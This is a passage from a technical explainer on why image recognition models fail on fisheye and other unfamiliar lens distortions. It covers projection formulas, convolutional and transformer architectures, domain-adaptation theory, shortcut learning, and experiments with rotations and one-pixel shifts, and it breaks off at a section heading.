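# Why image recognition models fail on fisheye and other unfamiliar distortions

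## Lenses, image classifiers and distribution shift

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a set of categories, such as "chair", "dog" or "bus". Engineers train these models on large numbers of labelled photographs, most of which come from ordinary cameras, whose lenses keep straight lines straight. A fisheye lens takes in roughly half of its surroundings at once, but it bends straight lines and squeezes whatever lies near the edge of the frame. Security systems, headsets and cars use fisheye lenses because a few of them can cover a whole scene. For example, *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used four fisheye cameras, each with a horizontal view of 190°, to record the full circle around a car.

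A classifier trained on ordinary photographs will usually label a chair correctly when it appears in the middle of one. When the same chair is photographed through a fisheye lens and falls at the edge of the frame, its legs look curved, its seat looks tilted and narrower, and it covers far fewer pixels. The same model may then fail to recognize it.

The chair example is an illustration, but *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) measured something close to it. The paper tested a detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and classifies it. The detector was trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled categories, including chairs. It found 40% of the objects in COCO photographs warped to imitate a fisheye lens, while a detector trained on warped photographs found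 77%. Both figures cover all 80 categories and come from simulated distortion, not a real fisheye lens.

In *Learning from THEODORE*, Scheck, Seidel and Hirtz (2020) further trained three object detectors on computer-generated fisheye views of rooms, then tested them on 301 real fisheye images from a ceiling camera. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding objects and avoiding false alarms. The detectors scored 0.85 to 0.90 for people but only 0.04 to 0.23 for chairs. The lens alone does not explain that gap, since the same detectors scored 0.82 to 0.98 for tables. A ceiling camera also sees chairs from above, an angle that is rare in ordinary photographs. Scheck and colleagues suspected that their artificial furniture varied too little and had the wrong textures.

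An object's position in the frame seems to affect detection in its own right. *Exploiting the Distortion-Semantic Interaction in Fisheye Data* (2023) reports that detection was worse near the edge of fisheye images than in the central part, even though most of the objects were near the edge and were about as large as the central ones.

Much of the evidence on fisheye images comes from detectors and from segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. Very few labelled fisheye photographs exist for plain classification. Athwale, Afrasiyabi and colleagues (2023), in *DarSwin*, knew of no such dataset, so they warped ordinary photographs. A detector has to locate an object as well as name it, so detector results may overstate how badly a classifier would do when given a centred object.

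### How a lens maps angle to distance

Light from a point in the scene reaches the camera at an angle θ to the optical axis, the line that runs straight through the middle of the lens. The lens sends that light to a point on the image at a distance r from the centre. If the lens is symmetrical about this axis, the rule linking r to θ fully describes the distortion. The rule contains a focal length f, which sets the scale of the image. Engineers usually express f in pixels.

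An ideal pinhole camera follows the perspective rule, r = f tan θ, where f is the distance from the pinhole to the image plane and r is how far from the image centre a ray lands if it enters at angle θ to the optical axis. The formula follows from the right triangle formed by the ray, the axis and the image plane. This is the only rule relating r to θ that keeps every straight line straight. As θ approaches 90°, tan θ grows without limit, so no flat perspective image, however large, can hold a 180° view.

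The simplest fisheye rule is equidistant projection, r = fθ, with θ in radians. Distance from the image centre grows in proportion to angle, so a ray at 90° lands only 1.57f from the centre. Real lenses can come close to this rule. Turkcan photographed a checkerboard 42 times through a lens with a view of about 200° and fitted four textbook rules to the corners. The equidistant rule placed them with a typical error of 4.4 pixels, a related rule called equisolid did marginally better at 4.3, and the other two did much worse. With the fitted focal length of 1,013 pixels, the equidistant rule puts light arriving at 60° about 1,061 pixels from the centre, while the perspective rule with the same f would put it at 1,755.

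When no textbook rule fits well enough, engineers use a polynomial: r = a₁θ + a₂θ² + … + aₙθⁿ. Calibrating a camera includes finding its coefficients. Yogamani and colleagues stopped at the fourth power for their car cameras because higher powers added no accuracy. Another common version, the Kannala–Brandt model, uses only odd powers of θ.

The spherical model needs a single number for the strength of the distortion, ξ, which runs from 0 to 1. It works in two steps. Each point of the scene moves along its ray onto a sphere of radius 1 around the camera, where it sits sin θ to the side of the axis and cos θ forward of the sphere's centre. A pinhole projection then carries the sphere onto the image, from a point set back behind that centre by ξ. Seen from there, the point lies ξ + cos θ ahead, which gives

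r = f sin θ / (ξ + cos θ).

With ξ = 0, the formula reduces to the perspective rule, f tan θ. With ξ = 1, it reduces to f tan(θ/2), which is half the stereographic fisheye rule, r = 2f tan(θ/2), given in *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022).

The table works all of this out for one ray, at θ = 60°.

| Rule | Formula | r at 60° | r at 60° with the centre at equal scale |
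|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | f tan θ | 1.73f | 1.73f |
| Equidistant | fθ | 1.05f | 1.05f |
| Spherical, ξ = 0.4 | f sin θ / (0.4 + cos θ) | 0.96f | 1.35f |
| Spherical, ξ = 1 | f sin θ / (1 + cos θ) | 0.58f | 1.15f |

The last column corrects the third for changes in image size. Raising ξ at a fixed f shrinks the whole picture, including the centre, because the spherical formula gives roughly fθ / (1 + ξ) for small angles. Some of the drop from 1.73f to 0.58f is therefore a reduction in size, which a larger f would undo. Multiplying by 1 + ξ removes this reduction and leaves only the change of shape. After this correction, the equidistant rule pulls the 60° ray further in than even the strongest spherical setting does.

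Researchers like the spherical model because one parameter controls the amount of distortion, but it only approximates a real lens. When Yogamani and colleagues fitted it to their own camera, it differed from the calibrated curve by about four pixels at small angles and by more at large ones. Whichever formula a simulation uses, warping an ordinary photograph cannot add parts of the scene that the original camera never recorded.

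### Moved pixels, spread light and changed values

A lens that follows one of these rules produces geometric distortion, which moves the content of the image to new places. A small patch may look much as it did before, but the arrangement of patches changes. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a work on models that control robots from camera images, makes the same distinction. Its geometric changes alter the spatial structure of the image but preserve local appearance, and their severity grows with how far things move.

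Optical aberration is a different fault, in which an imperfect lens fails to bring the light from one point back together at one point, so the point spreads into a smudge or its colours separate. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) introduced OpticsBench, which tests classifiers on such faults. It blurs images without moving the objects in them, using patterns modelled on real lens faults, such as astigmatism and coma (a comet-shaped smear), at five severities. A variant spreads only the red and green channels, which produces coloured fringes.

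Noise leaves positions alone too, and changes the values recorded at each pixel. Grain in a dark photograph is the familiar example.

Test suites usually group image distortions by type. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) sorts 49 kinds of image change into noise, blur, weather, digital and geometric groups to test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The grouping matters because a model that handles grain or blur may still fail on geometric changes, such as one that makes a chair look bent.

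A real fisheye image mixes the families to some degree. According to *3D Object Detection from a Single Fisheye Image* (2020), objects at the same depth become smaller, rotated and deformed as they move away from the image centre. Shrinking loses detail. In the driving scenes of *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* (2025), objects covered only about 15% of the pixel area they would have had in a pinhole image. Rectification can warp the image back towards perspective, but it can't restore detail the sensor never captured.

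### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A classifier turns that list into one score per category. Two designs dominate, and they compute the scores differently.

A convolutional network passes small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. One such kernel might be three pixels wide and three high, with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. At each position, the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. If a vertical edge separates dark pixels (value 0) on the left from bright ones (value 1) on the right, the sum is 3. If the edge slants at 45°, the sum falls to 2, and for a horizontal edge it is 0. This kernel therefore detects vertical edges, and its sums across the image form a map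 of where those edges are.

Each layer of the network applies many kernels, and the next layer applies its own kernels to the resulting maps. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero or applies a similar function. At intervals it also reduces the resolution, so each later value summarises a larger part of the picture. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to corners and textures, and the last ones to arrangements such as four legs under a seat. A final layer converts these features into category scores, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. The layers before it, which turn pixels into features, are called the backbone.

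A convolutional network uses the same kernel at every position. If a chair moves left in the image, its features move left by the same amount, which is called translation equivariance. This is efficient for ordinary photographs, since a kernel that detects a chair leg in one place detects it everywhere. Under a fisheye lens, the leg changes shape as it moves across the frame. In *Convolution kernel adaptation to calibrated fisheye*, Berenguel-Baeta, Santos-Villafranca and colleagues (2024) identify this as the reason sharing weights across positions stops working well.

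A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 patches for the photograph above. The model multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a table of weights to get a vector, called a token, and also uses information about the patch's position. In the next step, called attention, the model computes three vectors from each token, known as the query, key and value. It compares each patch's query with the keys of the others, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and replaces the token with a mixture of the values in those proportions. The output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and B is a correction for relative position that some transformers include. After several rounds of attention, the token for a patch of chair leg can contain information about the seat on the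 other side of the image. A final layer again produces category scores.

Attention itself does not require neighbouring patches to form a regular grid, so a transformer assumes less about geometry than a convolutional network does, but lens distortion still affects it. Athwale and colleagues point out that the usual square patches ignore the lens. A patch near the rim of a fisheye frame covers a different span of angles from one at the centre, yet the same weights turn both into tokens.

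### Training, fine-tuning and held-out tests

These weights start as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them. The model produces scores for a labelled image, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. If that category is "chair", the loss is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats the cycle over millions of images. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from the weights of a model that already works and continues on new data, usually with far fewer images and far less computing time.

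A model can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so engineers hold some images back from training. Yogamani and colleagues split their driving images 6:1:3 into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set used only for the final measurement. Accuracy on the test set estimates how well the model will do on new images of the same sort. If every image in the collection was taken through an ordinary lens, a high test score does not estimate accuracy on fisheye images.

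Berenguel-Baeta and colleagues trained a convolutional network to segment indoor scenes, using a dataset of about 70,000 perspective images of building interiors, and held out one area of the buildings for testing. They scored the network by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the categories, on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 33.3 on perspective images from the held-out area and 15.1 on synthetic fisheye images with a 195° view. Fine-tuning it on fisheye images for that lens raised the score to 29.5 and took five to seven hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

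Fine-tuning recovered about four-fifths of the loss. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fisheye images, because a wider view contains more objects, which alone makes it harder to segment. The team found a similar pattern for a lens with a 165° view, with results of 15.1 before fine-tuning and 27.7 after.

### Distribution shift, and retraining for each variant

Statisticians describe a collection of labelled images as a sample from a probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y is its label. A distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training data. Packt's *Being robust against dataset shift* defines covariate shift as a distribution shift in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given the image, P(Y | X), stays the same.

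In label shift, the categories become more or less common, as when a classifier trained on images of living rooms is used in a furniture warehouse. In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, as when a shop decides to file stools under "chair". An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike anything in the training data in the respect being tested. A fisheye image is OOD in its geometry for a model trained only on perspective images.

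Gangopadhyay and Wong (2026), in *From Perspective to Fisheye Depth Estimation and Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, treat fisheye distortion as a covariate shift, because the lens changes how a chair looks but not its correct label. In their account, the lens displaces pixels, so the model's local operations combine different pixels than before and produce features that differ from those the later layers learned to use.

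The description fits simulated distortion well, since the experimenter warps a labelled photograph and keeps the label. It is an idealisation for a real fisheye camera, because the wider view brings more objects into the frame and changes how often each category appears. Where the lens has squeezed a chair into a few dozen pixels, it may also be impossible to tell from the image whether the object was a chair or a stool, so the probability of the label given the image changes too. A drop in accuracy on real fisheye images can therefore have several causes, and only controlled warping isolates the geometric one.

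The standard remedy is to collect new labelled data and retrain the model separately for every lens, strength or type of distortion it will be used with. This often works. *FUSEye* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent COCO-trained detector on real images from the right-hand mirror camera of the WoodScape cars. The detector's average precision for cars, people and buses was 0.148, and full fine-tuning on fisheye images raised it to 0.316.

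Fine-tuning on images from a real camera requires people to label them, whereas simulated distortion needs almost no new labeling because a program can warp the existing boxes and outlines along with the photographs. Gangopadhyay and Wong warn that fine-tuning for one camera may degrade a model on cameras it handled before, and that keeping a separate model for each camera makes a system with several kinds of camera harder to run. Athwale and colleagues found that a network trained naively for one lens tends to overfit to that lens and does poorly on another. If each lens needs its own weights, a robot with one ordinary camera and two different fisheye lenses would need three sets, and replacing either fisheye lens with a different kind could mean collecting data again.

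## What theory says about a model facing a new lens

The mathematical guarantees behind a test score assume that all the images come from one distribution. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of 10,000 held-out photographs. If future images are independent draws from the same distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the true error within 1.4 percentage points of 5% with 95% confidence. The same assumption underlies guarantees that, with enough training images, a model's error on them is close to its error on new ones. Fisheye images come from a different distribution, so testing on more ordinary photographs gives a more precise estimate of the error on ordinary photographs but doesn't measure the error on fisheye images.

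### A bound on the error under a new lens

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can still be guaranteed when the two distributions differ. Their setting has a source domain with plenty of labelled data and a target domain with little or none. Here the source is perspective photographs and the target is fisheye images. The theorem covers classifiers with two possible answers, such as "chair" and "no chair". For every classifier h in a family H (for instance, all possible settings of one network's weights),

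εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + λ.

The left side is the target error, the share of fisheye images that h gets wrong. The first term on the right is the source error, which ordinary training reduces.

D is the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. D is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. It does not reflect differences between the domains that no classifier in the family could respond to.

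The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, the classifier in the family for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both kinds of image, so training on perspective photographs cannot be expected to produce one.

The proof compares h with the best joint model. On a fisheye image, h can be wrong only if the best joint model is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½D higher on fisheye images than on perspective images. On perspective images, they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½D gives the bound.

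If the source error is 5%, λ is 4% and D is 1, the bound caps the fisheye error at 59%. Actual errors of 6% and 58% would both satisfy it, so the bound allows for failure but does not predict it.

For fisheye images the cap is probably even less informative. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this kind of divergence can be estimated from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. Fisheye images are easy to spot because of their curved door frames and dark corners. *Fisheye3R* (Duan, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a method for adapting 3D reconstruction models, uses a classifier as simple as one linear layer to recognise the camera type from a model's internal features. If the family H can separate the two kinds of image perfectly, ½D reaches 1 and the cap allows an error of 100%.

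Estimating D from a finite sample adds another term, 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m). Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is, m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With v and m both at one million, this term alone is more than 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem helps identify what matters, but it cannot forecast a modern network's accuracy.

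Some evidence suggests that λ can be small even when transfer fails. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on eight kinds of image, some distorted and some not. It reached high accuracy on all of them but did badly on a type of noise left out of its training. A good joint model was evidently possible, but training without that noise did not produce it. Their distortions did not include a lens warp, so the same pattern remains to be shown for fisheye images.

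### Why a fixed label is not enough

A new lens can be treated as a covariate shift, in which the image changes but its correct label does not. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption guarantees very little. One of its examples places twelve evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between target and source. The target points are all labeled "yes" and the source points "no". The available classifiers choose a cut and answer "yes" to its left and "no" to its right. A classifier that is perfect on the source must put its cut no further right than the first source point, so it gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

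Covariate shift holds in this example because no point belongs to both domains, so no point can have two different labels. Much the same is true of perspective and fisheye images, since a fisheye photograph of a room is practically never pixel-for-pixel identical to a perspective one. The assumption that each image keeps its label does not determine which fisheye image corresponds to which perspective image.

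The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two conditions, a small divergence or a small λ, cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks labelled target examples. It also shows that a common remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target, makes the error much worse in some cases. With a new lens, the training set may contain few such examples, and no weighting of straight door frames produces a curved one.

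Another remedy is to train the model to produce features with similar distributions for both cameras. This lowers the divergence but can increase errors if some objects appear more often in one camera's images than in the other's. Suppose people appear in half of the perspective images and a tenth of the fisheye images. If the features have identical distributions, the classifier will predict "person" equally often for both cameras. If it is perfect on the perspective images, it will therefore predict "person" for half of the fisheye images, and at least 40% of its fisheye predictions will be wrong.

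Engineers usually know the formula for the lens, which these theorems leave out. They can use it to warp a labelled photograph into a labelled example of the target geometry, so the impossibility result does not apply.

### When moving an object no longer shifts its image

The bound treats a lens like any other change of distribution, but geometry explains more specifically what goes wrong. If S shifts an image by some number of pixels and F is a convolutional layer, translation equivariance means that F(Sx) = S F(x) for any image x. Later layers have lower resolution, so the equality is only approximate for a whole network, but it still holds fairly well.

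Under perspective projection, a flat object of width W that faces the camera at depth Z has an image of width fW/Z. As *3D Object Detection from a Single Fisheye Image* notes, Z is the distance along the optical axis, so the object can move sideways without changing size in the image. Its image only shifts, which the network handles well. Under a fisheye lens, the same movement also changes the object's size and shape in the image.

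Yogamani and colleagues and the survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) describe this as a loss of translation invariance. Strictly, the network keeps that property, since shifting the pixels of a fisheye image still shifts the features. But the assumption that moving an object in the world amounts to shifting its pixels no longer holds.

Any flat image of a sphere must change some distances, which *Tangent Images for Mitigating Spherical Distortion* (2019) traces to a theorem by Gauss. The paper also reports that a network's accuracy on handwritten digits dropped significantly after only a little pincushion distortion, which stretches an image towards its corners. A fisheye lens compresses the corners instead, so the result shows sensitivity to warping in general.

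The size of the effect follows from the lens rules. Along the line from the image centre, the lens magnifies a small ball at angle θ from the optical axis by dr/dθ, the rate at which distance from the image centre, r, grows with θ. The rays at angle θ trace a circle of circumference 2π sin θ on a sphere of radius 1, and the lens maps it to a circle of circumference 2πr on the image, so the sideways magnification is r / sin θ.

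At θ = 60°, the perspective rule r = f tan θ magnifies the ball by f / cos²θ = 4f radially and by f / cos θ = 2f tangentially, so its image is an ellipse stretched outwards, twice as long as it is wide. The equidistant rule r = fθ magnifies the ball by f radially and by fθ / sin θ = 1.21f tangentially, so its image is slightly flattened in the radial direction, with a radial-to-tangential ratio of 0.83:1.

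| Angle from axis | Perspective | Spherical, ξ = 0.4 | Spherical, ξ = 1 | Equidistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 80° | 5.76 | 1.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Each entry is the radial magnification divided by the tangential magnification. At ξ = 1, the strongest setting of the spherical model, a small ball stays round everywhere in the frame. By this measure alone, the perspective image is the most distorted of the four, so "distortion" here means a difference from the training images.

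The comparison at 60° also overstates how unfamiliar a small ball would look to most classifiers. An ordinary photograph with a 60° view ends 30° from the axis, where a ball appears only 1.15 times as long radially as it is wide. A model trained on such photographs has seen slightly stretched balls and would now see slightly flattened ones. A flat poster parallel to the image plane changes more. Perspective keeps a square poster square at any position, while the equidistant rule makes it only 0.41 times as long radially as it is wide at 60°, though it still resembles an ordinary photograph of a poster seen at a slant.

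Objects that cover a wide angle are probably the larger difficulty, because the new lens changes each part differently. For example, a door edge might be two metres tall, one metre ahead of the camera and one metre to its right, with the camera at half the door's height. In an equidistant image 224 pixels wide with a 180° view, the middle of the edge lies 56 pixels from the vertical centre line and its ends lie 48 pixels from it. The straight edge therefore bows by eight pixels and leans about 19° from the vertical at its ends.

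### Filters and patches near the edge of the frame

Suppose a convolution filter detects edges that slant at 45°, and the network applies it to a point 60° to the right of the optical axis. Replacing the perspective image with an equidistant one of the same focal length multiplies horizontal lengths there by 0.25 and vertical lengths by 0.60, so an edge that slanted at 45° now slants at about 68°. The filter responds less, filters for steeper edges respond more, and the next layer receives a combination of responses that may have corresponded to something else during training.

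The bowed door edge is almost straight and slightly tilted within the area each small filter covers, so the early layers may still detect it. Later layers cover larger areas and may have learned to detect door frames whose parts form a straight column.

*Spherical CNNs* (Cohen, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) concludes that a naive convolutional network applied to a flattened sphere is "destined to fail", because distortion that varies across the image makes shared weights ineffective. That seems too strong for a fisheye camera. A network has many filters and can learn several distorted versions of a chair leg, and ordinary networks do improve when fine-tuned on fisheye images. Yogamani and colleagues make the weaker claim that learning the distortion implicitly is inefficient.

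Depth is a harder case. *3D Object Detection from a Single Fisheye Image* argues that a shift-invariant network cannot be expected to learn depth from a raw fisheye image, however much labelled data it has, because an object's size in the image depends on its position as well as its depth. This argument assumes that the network has no information about position. In practice, networks get some position information from the padding around the image border, and transformers receive it explicitly.

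If mismatched geometry is the cause, changing the shape of the filters should help even if their weights stay the same. *Adapting CNNs for Fisheye Cameras without Retraining* (Griffiths and Dansereau, 2024) introduces a layer called RectConv that does this. For each position in the image, the method uses the camera's calibration to project the filter's sampling points into three-dimensional space. It places a regular flat grid there, touching the viewing surface at the centre point, and projects the grid back onto the fisheye image. The filter then reads pixels from these new locations, so its input roughly matches a perspective view of that part of the scene. Later layers use the same offsets, scaled to their lower resolution. Berenguel-Baeta and colleagues also deform their filters according to position, using the Kannala–Brandt lens model, which can handle views wider than 180°.

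The correction is not exact, because the new locations fall between pixels and the program has to interpolate. Griffiths and Dansereau trained a small network to tell cats from dogs, then ran the original on rectified images and the converted version on distorted copies of the same images. A perfect conversion would have given identical outputs, but the converted network's outputs were shifted. They suspect that small interpolation errors build up from layer to layer. This counts against the survey's expectation that deformable filters would effectively solve the distortion problem.

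The same mismatch affects a vision transformer through its patches. In the 224-pixel fisheye frame used for the door, a square patch of 16 pixels at the centre spans about 13° of the scene. In an ordinary photograph of the same size with a 60° view, it spans less than 5°. A chair 13° wide would cover nearly three patches in the photograph but only one in the fisheye frame. The area a patch covers also changes shape away from the centre. At 60° from the axis, it still spans 13° radially but only about 11° tangentially. Duan and colleagues attribute the failures of 3D reconstruction models to fisheye features that fall outside the range learned from perspective images. Experiments with adapted models have measured such shifts in features.

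Attention-based models can divide the image in other ways. *Spherical Transformer* (2022) avoids a flat projection, which reduces the distortion. Athwale and colleagues divide the frame into rings and wedges, like a dartboard, with each ring covering the same range of θ. With four rings reaching to 90°, each ring is 0.39f wide under the equidistant rule. Under the spherical model at ξ = 1, the widths are 0.20f, 0.22f, 0.25f and 0.33f from the centre outwards. According to *DarSwin-Unet* (2024), which builds on this design, changing the patch sizes in this way adapts the model to any lens with a known distortion curve. This method, like RectConv, therefore depends on calibration.

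### Shortcuts and texture

Geometry describes how a new lens changes the input, but how much the change matters depends on which parts of the input a model uses. Many different rules can label the training photographs correctly, and nothing in training favors the one that will still work with a new lens.

*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass was a reliable cue in its training data. Similarly, a model might identify a door by a long, perfectly vertical line. That rule may work on almost every ordinary photograph but fail when a fisheye lens bows the door's edge.

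For some years, texture was the best-known candidate for such a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two categories, they chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22% of the time. After the team trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, the network chose shape 81% of the time and also handled many image distortions better.

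Later work weakened both the explanation and the proposed cure. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that texture bias depended heavily on how engineers prepared the training images. Aggressive random cropping increased it, while blur, noise and colour changes reduced it. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) trained networks that had a stronger shape bias but were no more robust. They attributed the earlier gains to the varied styles in the training images and considered shape bias a by-product.

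Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that a forced choice between two cues shows which one determines a model's answer, but not how much the model relies on either. They removed shape, texture and colour information separately and found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. Newer architectures and training methods reduced that reliance considerably.

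The two accounts lead to different predictions for a fisheye lens. A smooth warp barely changes the texture of a small patch, especially near the centre, so a model that relied only on texture should tolerate moderate distortion better than it tolerates noise. A model that relies on pieces of outline should also do fairly well while the pieces stay nearly straight, then get worse as they tilt and flatten towards the edge of the frame. Neither account implies that a model must fail on fisheye images, and a fixed texture bias is too simple a description of current models to explain such failures alone.

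### The no-free-lunch argument

A more sweeping argument, based on the no free lunch theorems, is that no model could ever handle every distortion. According to the version of these theorems for classification, all learning methods are equally accurate on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible way of labelling them. For example, three unseen images can be labelled "chair" or "not chair" in eight ways. Whatever a model answers, it gets an average of 1.5 images right across the eight. A model that is more accurate than another on some problems must therefore be less accurate on others.

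The average, however, gives equal weight to worlds in which slightly bending a chair's legs turns it into a dog. Geirhos and colleagues reply that only distorted natural images matter, and these are a narrow part of this space. They also note that people were more accurate than three well-known networks of the time on most of the twelve image changes tested, including many that people could never have seen before in that exact form. Good performance on many distortions at once is therefore possible in principle.

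The reply to the theorem holds, but the human evidence is limited because none of the twelve image changes tested was a lens warp. The closest were rotation and three "eidolon" settings, which scramble local detail. The experiment also cannot distinguish a general ability from the effects of a lifetime of varied visual experience.

A calibrated lens sends each angle to a known distance from the centre, so a program can work out where every pixel came from. The warp itself leaves the categories distinguishable, although the camera loses resolution. Some other distortions make one category look like another. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and no classifier can label both correctly without knowing that the image was turned. In such cases, the λ term in the domain adaptation bound is large, and no amount of training will remove the error.

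### What experiments can check

If local geometry causes most of the loss in accuracy, the loss should grow gradually as ξ increases. It should be greater for objects near the edge of the frame than for central objects of the same pixel size, and greater for objects that span a wide angle than for those that span a narrow angle but cover as many pixels. A sharp drop in accuracy after a barely visible warp would instead suggest that the model relies on a fragile shortcut.

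Filters or patches matched to the lens should recover accuracy that ordinary ones lose, even if the training data didn't include that lens. Any accuracy gap that remains after a good geometric match would have to come from something else, such as lost resolution, interpolation or the different mix of objects in a wider view.

The bound suggests that training on one distortion should help most with others that produce similar images. A model trained at ξ = 0.4 should do better at 0.5 than at 1, and there is no particular reason to expect this training to help with noise. The bound does not guarantee this ordering, so only tests on distortions left out of training can establish it.

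According to the theory of shortcut learning, two classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs may perform very differently on warped ones, because they reached that accuracy using different cues. If accuracy on warped images closely followed accuracy on ordinary ones across many models, the choice of cue would explain little of the difference between models.

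## Tests of trained models on distortions they have not seen

The most direct way to test these predictions is to compare a trained model's accuracy on the same labelled images before and after distortion, without changing its weights. Most such experiments have used image changes much simpler than fisheye distortion.

### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted photographs from ImageNet, a 1,000-category collection that researchers commonly use to train and test classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. ResNet-50 labelled 76.0% of the original photographs correctly, and 63.4% after one random rotation and shift. Accuracy fell more with random rotations alone (to 67.9%) than with random shifts alone (to 73.2%), roughly as one would expect from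 a network built around translation equivariance.

The team then tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on every photograph, and counted the network as correct only if it gave the right label every time. Accuracy fell to 31.4%. With only ten random combinations per photograph, it fell to 47.8%, so the failures were not hard to find.

Some of this drop could have come from lost content, since shifting a photograph cuts off a strip along one side. To check, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the photographs with black so that nothing left the frame, and trained a network on these padded images. Random movements lowered its accuracy from 73.6% to 46.6%, a larger drop than before, so missing content was not the main cause.

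*Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories. The network's accuracy was 99% on the original images and 82% after a rotation of 20°. The team also tried 600 random combinations of zoom, rotation, horizontal and vertical shift, brightness and artificial rain. Accuracy stayed at 85% or better for only 27 of them, although these rotations went up to 90°. The 99% may be too high, because the team used 5,000 images, exactly a tenth the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and the network may have trained on some of them.

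### A shift of one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks on changes that nobody would notice. They moved or resized each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and counted how often a network's top label changed.

How often a one-pixel shift changed the label depended heavily on how the images were prepared. Moving a square crop of the photograph by one pixel changed the label about 5% to 14% of the time. Moving a shrunken copy of the photograph by one pixel inside a black frame changed the label 11% to 29% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from this second method, which is less natural.

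Azulay and Weiss traced these sharp changes after a barely visible movement to the way convolutional networks reduce resolution. At some layers, a network keeps only, say, every second value of a feature map. Suppose a kernel responds to a chair leg only when the leg lies exactly in the middle of its window. If the response falls on an even-numbered position, the network keeps it. If the image then moves by one pixel, the response falls on an odd-numbered position and is discarded. After all its reductions, one of the networks they tested keeps one position in 60 along each axis, so only one shift in 3,600 leaves its output exactly unchanged.

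A feature map survives this treatment if it varies smoothly enough. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. If the kept values are enough to reconstruct the rest by interpolation, then

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is the interpolation formula. Summing over all x gives K Σᵢ r(xᵢ), with K the same for every kept position. The total of the kept values is then proportional to the total of the full map, and a shift does not alter the full total. A network that classifies by these totals would give the same answer wherever the object was. The condition, from the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, is that the network samples at least twice as often as the fastest variation in the map. Modern networks break it in their later layers. When the researchers trained classifiers on the early layers alone, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5%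 of the answers, and the share rose with depth.

The same argument applies when regions of a picture move by different amounts, provided each feature moves together with its surroundings. A lens warp nearly does this to small features, though it also rotates and squeezes them. Poor sampling may therefore also cause errors on fisheye images, in addition to mismatched filters and shortcuts, and reshaping a filter to fit the lens would not fix the sampling.

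### Larger training sets

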